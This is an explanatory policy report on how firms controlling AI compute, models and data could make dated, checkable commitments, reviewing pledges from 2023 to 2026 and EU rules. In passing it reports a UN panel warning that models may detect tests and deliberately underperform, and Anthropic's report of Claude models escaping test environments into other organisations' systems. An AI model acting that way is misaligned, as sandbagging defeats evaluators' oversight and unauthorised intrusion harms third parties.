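# Dated commitments for firms that control AI compute, models and data: disclosure, risk management and support for less-resourced countries

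## What is a time-bound commitment, and which firms would make one?

A time-bound commitment is a firm's promise to do something by a calendar date, within a set time after an event, or at a fixed interval. In AI policy, the term applies mainly to the few firms that control the computing power, models and data behind advanced AI. One of them might promise to publish its safety tests within thirty days of releasing a model, or to pay for training places in poorer countries by the end of 2028. A commitment becomes an obligation once a law or contract imposes it and somebody can enforce it.

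Interest in dated commitments has grown because there are already many general promises. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, a co-chair speaking for Costa Rica told delegates that the world "does not need more AI principles" and lacks a common way to prove that anyone carries them out. The transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, also records a request for shared terms, consistent documentation and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 dialogue.

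### Compute, models and data

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, splits AI into three layers, and the split matters here because different firms hold each one.

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and people count it in chips, in chip-hours or in arithmetic operations. Data is the text, code, images and recordings from which a model learns. A model is what training produces: a very large set of numbers, the weights, that turns a request into an answer. Models are a product, but they are also an input. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that developers increasingly need access to frontier models, the most capable of the day, to build the next generation. (The panel counts engineering talent as an input too. Talent can resign,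 which makes it an awkward thing to attach a firm's duties to.)

Some firms control only one input. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. According to the panel, one company has at least 80% of the world market at each of these steps. CoreWeave buys chips and rents them out. Reddit sells licences to its two decades of human conversation but does not train a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have some of the best models but own very few chips.

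Google controls compute, models and data. It trains the Gemini models and runs Search and YouTube. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, about three-quarters of its compute comes from chips it designed. Meta comes close, with its own models and the data from Facebook and Instagram, but it buys most of its chips from other companies.

These roles change quickly. Elon Musk's xAI was the only stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute. It is now part of SpaceX, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to its competitor Anthropic. A rule that permanently classified firms as developers or suppliers would have been out of date within months.

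### How concentrated the inputs are

Most of the figures on ownership come from one research group, Epoch AI, which pieces them together from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the method and its weaknesses, one of which is that some data centres belong jointly to a technology firm and outside investors.

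Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

Owning is a different matter from using. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates of what five frontier developers (firms that train models at or near the highest level of the day) had at their disposal in December 2025:

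| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly rents, from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly rents, from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company |
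| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. So the five used about two-fifths to half of the world's working supply. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and other cloud customers.

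The usual estimate by country is that the United States has 75% of the computing power and China 15%. This estimate appears in the United Nations panel's report, UN News (2026) and the Costa Rican co-chair's speech, but these are not independent confirmations. The panel's numbers cover the 500 largest known clusters in 2025 and give all other countries 10%. They match what Epoch AI computed from its own list of clusters as of May 2025, which is probably their source, so the estimate is about a year and a half old. The Chinese share is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the same data, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the list covers only part of it.

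Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dated 27 October 2026, uses customs records rather than a list of clusters to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier estimate, based on clusters, gives a similar American share, which supports that figure. The Chinese share remains uncertain because Epoch's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle of that range would be about a third of all the compute China has.

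The best count of countries that host AI compute comes from a University of Oxford study, summarised in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The researchers checked 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them, spread over 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips fit for training models; the other nine had chips that could only run them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. Deloitte, also citing Oxford, gives 34 countries. By either count, about 160 of the United Nations' 193 member states host no AI compute.

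That agrees with the figure of "more than 150 countries" in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), which attributes it to the International Telecommunication Union. The paper also says that Africa and South America have none, but the Oxford count contradicts this.

"None" needs a qualification, because the Oxford count covers nine large cloud companies. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes this method, notes that it records whether a type of chip is present but not how many there are, and that it leaves out private clusters and government machines. A country counted as having none may therefore still have a university cluster. Countries that do host AI compute may have little say over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate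 48% of them by investment value.

Models show the same pattern. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, with private firms behind 91% of the total. There is no similar ranking for data because data has no common unit. Forum posts and medical scans can't be converted into each other the way chips can. The closest measure is language coverage. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the data that developers use to train and test models covers a small fraction of them.

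### The six parts of a commitment

Take a pledge of a familiar sort: "We will support AI skills in Africa." A firm could keep it with a single webinar, and nobody could ever show that the firm had broken it. A checkable commitment answers six questions: who will do what, after which trigger (the event that starts the clock), by when, with what evidence, and with what consequence if it fails. Here is the same pledge with all six, using invented numbers:

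| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who | Company X, with every subsidiary it controls and any later owner |
| Does what | Pays for a twelve-month course in building and testing AI models for 600 people at four public universities, in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, with 500 chip-hours for each person |
| After which trigger | The signing of a host agreement with each university |
| By when | The course opens within nine months after signature, and in any case by 30 September 2028 |
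| Evidence | By 31 December 2029, a public table of enrolments, completions and chip-hours used, which each university's registrar confirms in writing |
| Consequence | For every place short of 600, Company X pays $10,000 to the universities within sixty days |

The small phrases matter most. The commitment binds "any later owner" because AI firms change hands, as xAI did. It sets a deadline of "in any case by 30 September 2028" because Company X controls the trigger and could otherwise put off the deadline forever by never signing. The registrar's letter means that the firm does not judge its own compliance. If the host agreement repeats the last line, the commitment becomes an obligation, since a university can then sue for the money.

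A firm could still meet this commitment with a bad course, because it counts people who finish a course. A stricter version might require exam results from an outside body, but this would add paperwork for universities that may have few staff to spare.

### Four clocks

A calendar date works well for a task that a firm does once and can plan, such as opening a training centre or publishing a first safety framework (the document in which a developer says what dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them). A shared deadline also lets outsiders compare firms by whether they met it. Calendar dates work badly for unpredictable events, because a report due every 1 March could leave an accident on 2 March undisclosed for almost a year.

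For accidents and model releases, it is better to count the deadline from a trigger, such as a set number of hours after the firm learns of an incident or a set number of days before or after a launch. The trigger then has to be defined, which is difficult. "Release" used to be easy to date, but the United Nations panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. A deadline tied to public release would never apply to a model that the firm keeps for its own staff or a few chosen customers. "First use outside the team that trained it" would be a safer wording.

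Quantities that change continuously, such as chips held or money spent, should be reported at fixed intervals, with the length depending on how fast they change. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A stock growing at that rate would triple between annual reports but grow by about 30% between quarterly ones.

The fourth clock is an expiry or review date for the rule itself. If nobody acts by an expiry date, the commitment lapses, whereas it stays in force after a missed review date. A threshold that will become outdated needs a review date. An exemption, such as one for small firms or a new kind of model, is better with an expiry date, so that those who benefit have to argue for it again.

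Many commitments need more than one deadline. The course above has two, and a sensible drafter would add a third, for reviewing the 600 places after the first year.

### Deciding who is covered

The most common test is a training compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies to the model and its developer. A big advantage of this test is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, so duties can start early. The threshold covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers of very large models, but not small firms or most universities.

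A fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated in two ways. First, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models has been thin since early 2025. If a legislature set the threshold at the size of today's largest run, then at that rate the largest run two years later would be 16 to 25 times the threshold, and firms well behind the leaders would have crossed it too. Second, capable models fall below the threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and comparable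 results on several benchmarks. A final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

Revenue is simpler to check, because large firms already have auditors, and it follows ability to pay, which matters if the duty is to contribute money. But it is a poor test of danger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so a threshold set to cover the two American companies could miss all six, even though open-weight models (models that anyone can download) such as DeepSeek's are not far behind in quality. A revenue threshold would also miss a rich laboratory with no product yet, and would cover a large retailer or advertising company for income unrelated to AI unless the rule includes a way to separate the two. Last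 year's accounts can also be badly out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what people worry about. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, its size and its maker's income hardly matter. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so this criterion cannot trigger duties before training. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The United Nations panel adds two worse problems: models may recognise when they are being tested and may then perform below their ability, and the firms under evaluation design most of the safety tests themselves. A firm that wanted to stay below a capability threshold would therefore have some room to do so.

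A count of the chips a firm owns would cover firms that the other tests leave out, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Read literally, it would also exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. Including rented chips would mostly fix this, but the same chip would then count for both the firm that owns it and the firm that rents it. This double counting is harmless when deciding which firms must report, but it would be a serious problem when dividing costs among them. The rule must also specify when a chip starts to count, because at the end of 2025 at least four million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not running.

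A threshold set as a fixed number of chips would quickly become outdated. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. Two years later SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the table, had six times as many. New capacity is now doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The same amount of compute can also run more AI agents than before. Over one recent year, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A threshold relative to the market, such as "the ten largest holders" or "1% of world compute", would stay relevant longer, provided that a trustworthy source publishes the totals.

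None of the four tests is good enough alone. A reasonable design uses training compute as a simple first filter, then adds capability tests for models near or above the compute threshold. It uses revenue only for duties to pay, and it sets a review date for every threshold.

Even that design leaves a gap for firms that supply AI developers. Rules for model developers apply when a firm trains or releases a model. When Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips, the rules apply to Anthropic. Amazon has obligations for the models it trains itself but none for renting out chips, although it knows who rents them, how many and for how long. Nvidia likewise has no obligations under these rules when it sells chips, nor does Reddit when it licenses its archive. These firms haven't evaded the rules, because supplying chips or data doesn't trigger a deadline.

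The remedy is to give each input its own trigger. A cloud company's commitment could apply when a customer rents more than a set amount of compute, a chipmaker's when a shipment exceeds a certain size, and a data holder's when it signs a licence for AI training. The supplier's duty would be narrower than the developer's. A cloud company can report that a very large training run took place and which customer paid for it. It usually cannot report what the model can do, so a commitment to report this would fail at the "evidence" line.

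Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that states with AI compute on their own territory are likely to be better able to impose rules on AI systems than states without it. About 160 countries have no AI compute from the big cloud providers, so a trigger tied to local data centres would cover no firms there. These countries would need a trigger tied to something that happens within their borders, such as the sale of an AI service to their citizens or the purchase of their data.

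## What have AI firms promised, and did they keep to the dates?

Since 2023, governments and a king have brought the big AI firms into six joint arrangements. Only one set a public deadline that has passed. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen firms promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France early the next year, and at least ten did. In the other five arrangements, the firms gave no date, gave a future date, or follow an unpublished timetable.

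There is little evidence on whether AI firms kept to their dates, but more on whether they kept their promises at all, most of it from one study of the oldest pledge.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen firms have signed the White House's three-page *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which contains eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more firms, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The scores in the right-hand column come from the study described below.

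| What the firms promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), in-house and with outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with each other and with governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights against theft and disloyal staff | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
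| Publish a report on each significant new model | 64% |
| Research the risks of AI to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and support training for students and workers | 35% |

None of the eight commitments has a date. The Biden administration announced that the firms would start immediately, and the firms said they intended to continue until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither specified whose regulations, so a firm could argue that a European law ended its promise to an American president, or that only an American law could. The sixth commitment comes closest to setting a deadline, because it promises a report for each significant public release. But the firms did not say how soon the report would follow, so one published a year after the release would still have kept the promise as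 worded.

Commitments about particular models covered fewer models than they might appear to. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it would not have covered any model from a firm that never overtook the leaders. In September the White House changed the threshold to the firm's own best model. This covered each firm's next flagship but still excluded smaller, cheaper models, however many people used them.

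Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most thorough attempt to check whether the firms kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: does the firm empower its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children? They searched what each of the sixteen firms had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point for each question if they found documents showing that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of firm and question. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

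The firms scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Firms that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. The two-month head start can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may reflect what a firm would have done without any pledge. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether they are right.

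The scores on individual questions are more revealing than the totals. All sixteen firms reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Two firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shown that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only firms to red-team for every kind of risk on the White House list. No firm earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

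Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, which the study reports as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Changing Palantir's score from one to the other would move the overall average by less than a percentage point.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a firm may well have done the work without publishing anything. The firms had promised publication for only one of the eight commitments, and they have a decent reason not to publish details of how they secure model weights. Some points were easy to get. Fourteen firms scored 100% on marking AI-generated content, many of them because they make no models that produce sound or images. The eight firms that do make such models still averaged 83.9%. Meta got the point for protecting children because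 it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The 53% means that a diligent outsider could confirm about half of the promises from public documents a year or more after most of the firms had signed, not that the firms kept half of them. The figure is now two years old.

Some firms had published their own accounts of their progress, but these didn't always show that the firms had met their commitments. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publicly releasing material about its models, but the researchers counted that as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, but didn't state that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments.

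Wang and colleagues recommend that every signatory publish a report of this kind, for instance six months after signing. If the White House had included such a clause in 2023, the first reports would have been due in January 2024, and nobody would have had to search through hundreds of documents. They also want commitments tailored to each firm. It made little sense to ask companies that hardly develop models to guard their model weights, and this may be the only reason for some of the zeros in that row.

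### Seoul, and the one deadline that has passed

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen firms agreed to the next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a deadline. Nine of them had also signed the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and xAI. No Chinese firm is included in either White House pledge, in 2023 or 2026.

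Firms without a safety framework promised to publish one before the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each framework would explain how the firm measures severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level. If a firm could not keep the risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

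Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so they didn't need to write new ones to meet the deadline. Naver published its own later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs within days of the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. That brought the total to ten of the sixteen signatories, including seven of the thirteen that had no framework when they signed.

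The remaining six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Ten is a minimum because firms in this group have published other material on AI safety, some of which a lenient reader might count as a framework. There is no official count because the sixteen firms had not agreed on what a document must contain to qualify.

The firms had more than eight months to publish, but six of them did so at nearly the same time in February, when ministers and journalists were about to meet and ask who had delivered. This is the best evidence so far that setting a date makes a difference. A vaguer promise to publish "in due course" would probably not have led so many firms to publish at once.

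Setting a date does not ensure that a firm will publish a finished framework on time. xAI published a draft and said it would release an updated version within three months, by May 2025, but the final version came out in August. The promise to publish a framework did not rule out a draft, and xAI faced no consequences for missing its own deadline.

The more important promise, not to build or release a model whose risks are too high, has no date and could not have one, because it applies only when a firm finds that its model has crossed a threshold the firm itself set. Outsiders can see that a document exists, but they cannot see a model that a firm decided not to train or a test result that it decided not to take seriously.

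On the day of the signing, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. People can now at least compare the ten published frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also welcomed the pledge that day but thought regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

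### New Delhi, where the deadline is the next summit

In February 2026, at the summit in New Delhi, Indian and foreign developers made two pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The firms promised to publish statistics "by the next AI Summit" on how people use their AI, and to work on testing models in more languages. They kept flexibility in their choice of tools and languages.

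The deadline is the next summit, which Switzerland is to host in 2027, so no firm has missed it yet. Tying the deadline to an event, as at Seoul, brings more attention to whether firms meet it, but it also leaves the date in the hosts' control. If they postponed the summit by six months, the statistics could come six months later too.

The bigger weakness is that a firm may be able to keep the first promise by carrying on as before. Anthropic had been publishing figures on the use of Claude since early 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT users that September. Judging whether the New Delhi pledge added anything would require comparing what firms publish by the summit with what they published before February 2026. Separate figures for each country would help, because a labour ministry in Nairobi can do little with a worldwide average.

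The promise to test in more languages is even looser. Developers test in so few languages that almost any addition counts as progress. A firm could keep its word by adding Dutch and Danish, although speakers of Hausa or Khmer probably need the tests more. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a useful test in a new language requires native speakers and local knowledge, which a firm can't always find on schedule. But the promise could have set a minimum number of languages and given the countries concerned a say in which ones. That would have added little burden and made the promise checkable.

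### Thirty days before release

The fourth arrangement is a government request, which firms can accept or decline. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before public release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also rules out any reading that would let the government turn the request into a licence or permit requirement.

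The main dispute was over the number of days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), relying on Semafor's reporting, attributes this to phone calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who argued that even a voluntary wait of 90 days would slow American firms against Chinese ones. OpenAI had supported the longer version, so the 30 days does not represent a single position shared by AI firms.

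This bargaining was over a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model one day before launch has still given access "up to 30 days" before release. The figure limits how long the government may ask firms to wait but sets no minimum testing time. If the government needs three weeks to test a model properly, the order should have specified at least three weeks.

Counting the 30 days back from public release is also a problem. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed officials and prompted the order, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company limited its release. The order might therefore not have covered it, unless officials and Anthropic agreed to treat limited release as release.

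Outsiders cannot find out whether the firms kept to the dates, because the government has not published the text of the arrangement. The test that decides which models it covers is classified. The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop this test. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), dated 3 August, suggests that the government was roughly on time, at least with a version for firms to comment on.

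Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Hackers could use a detailed test of hacking ability as a guide, and a developer that knew the exact pass mark could tune a model to fall just below it. But for each new model, a firm could publish the dates on which the government and the public got access without revealing anything about the test. Without those two dates, outsiders cannot tell whether firms have given the government 30 days of early access, three days or none.

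The arrangement addresses a gap in the 2023 record, in which only two of sixteen firms had shown that they shared non-public information with the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

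### The White House accord of 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's wording to these incidents.

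The accord has four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each firm is to:

1. monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not break into other systems;
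2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. put an independent committee of its board of directors in charge of overseeing all this, with reports from the teams and the auditors.

Large companies already handle their accounts this way, with controls, internal audit, external audit and a board committee. The structure is sound, and far more specific than anything the firms promised in 2023. It also goes further than the Seoul commitments, because it requires people with assigned duties, whereas Seoul asked for a written framework. In September, however, it included no dates. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the government also announced no means of enforcing the commitments,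 which Trump described as "morally binding".

Sixty-five days later, on 3 December, the six firms met the administration's AI task force, and that evening the White House published a statement with five dated steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the steps in a table. The version here adds the right-hand column.

| Step | Due | What an outsider could check |
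|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Nothing, unless the firm describes the team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the firm gives it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the firm publishes them |
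| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | That the meeting took place, if the firm confirms it |

The White House worded some of the five more firmly than others. In the passages that CNA (2026) quotes, the signatories "committed to" having the minimum standards in place by the end of January. For the last step, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date. A company that aimed for January but whose committee met in March would therefore not have broken its commitment. In September the same firms had promised such a committee without the qualifier "aim". It is odd that this step has the softest wording, since a board can usually arrange a meeting within eight weeks, while technical standards are hard to write.

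The order of the steps is also a little strange, because the firms must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to check against. This could be deliberate, as an auditor who arrives early can help set the standards. It could also mean that the auditor spends the first weeks waiting for them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A firm could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the first report in 2028, and still have met every deadline so far. The missing sixth step is a date for that first report, with at least a public summary.

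Reports differ on whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" and cites Semafor. But Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote of "official deadlines" under a "nonbinding accord", and Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, so "binding" looks like a mistake. LaCasse also writes that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a firm that missed a deadline.

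The case for an accord is that it got the government dated promises from six of the most important AI firms, the first due within four weeks, which Congress could not have done. Duball reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, considered an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and found consensus "elusive". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued instead that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. If all six firms have auditors and written standards by February, legislators would have something concrete to copy, but if several don't, Pascal's argument will be much stronger.

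Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own a large part of the world's AI compute, are not among the six signatories, although Amazon and Microsoft took part in the 2023 and Seoul pledges. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, did sign, but the four layers concern the training and use of models, so it has made promises about its models but not its chips.

None of the five steps was due when the White House published them, so there is no record of compliance yet. The roadmap will be the first test, because it is the only step the firms must take in public. On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to count how many of the six firms have announced one.

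### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, several developers signed ten principles in Britain. King Charles had invited them and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. They agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. The principles also refer to prudence, fairness and human dignity.

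LaCasse mentions no deadlines for the Dumfries House principles and finds it unclear whether they bind anyone. On that account, the text has only the first of the six parts of a checkable commitment, a list of who signed. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a firm had failed to be prudent. Costa Rica complained at the Global Dialogue in July that the world does not need more AI principles, and that complaint fits this text well.

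Still, general statements have sometimes led to dated ones. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 contained no deadlines for firms, and the Seoul commitments followed six months later. The accord of September 2026 had no dates until December. If the Ditchley Foundation or the British government wanted to add dates to these principles, "transparent by design" would be the easiest to start with, since a firm can publish a document by a set date.

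### The six arrangements compared

The promises have become more precise over time, but fewer firms have signed the most precise ones. Sixteen firms signed the 2023 White House list, which had no dates. Sixteen signed at Seoul, with one deadline almost nine months away. Six signed the 2026 accord, and they now have five deadlines within two months. This may be a coincidence, but it may also be because a firm risks little by signing a vague text, and because six American companies can agree on exact dates more easily than sixteen firms from several continents.

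No arrangement names a body to check whether the firms kept their promises and publish the results. The accord's external auditors come closest, but they report to the firm's own board. Wang and colleagues did the checking for 2023 on their own initiative, and the count for Seoul depends on what each observer accepts as a framework.

The six pledges offer very little to countries with few AI resources. The 2023 signatories promised to support training for students and workers, without mentioning any country, and the New Delhi commitments could lead to better tests in neglected languages. None of the six pledges commits firms to give poorer countries a stated amount of money, compute or training by a stated date. Some firms may well give such support on their own, but they haven't made it part of a joint pledge that others could hold them to.

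| Arrangement | Date | Evidence required | Consequence of a miss | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None; in force until regulation replaces them | A public report on each significant new model; nothing for the other seven commitments | None | Disclosure and risk, with a little capacity-building |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | The published framework | None | Risk and disclosure |
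| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | The next AI summit, for usage statistics; none for language tests | The published statistics | None | Disclosure, with some capacity-building |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days before a model's release | None in public | None | Risk |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An announced roadmap; nothing public for the other four steps | None announced | Risk |
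| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None reported | None reported | Unclear | Risk, in general terms |

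## Which deadlines already have the force of law?

The European Union and California already impose dated obligations on frontier developers, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to them since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission could not issue fines until a year later. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. South Korea and China have comparable duties, but South Korea's fines are lower and China's duties have a different target.

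All these laws apply to firms that train models or offer them to the public. The shortest deadlines are for accidents, and the most detailed European deadlines come from a voluntary code.

### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the related code of practice expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 firms. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

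A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The two weeks can start before training does. When it notifies, a firm may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The firm must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

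The later deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| What the developer owes | When |
|---|---|
| A confirmed safety framework | Within four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| Access to the full framework for the AI Office | Within five business days after the firm confirms it |
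| A review of the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the firm has reason to think the framework is failing |
| A model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the firm is acting in good faith and gets an interim report |
| An updated model report | At least every six months for the firm's most capable models |

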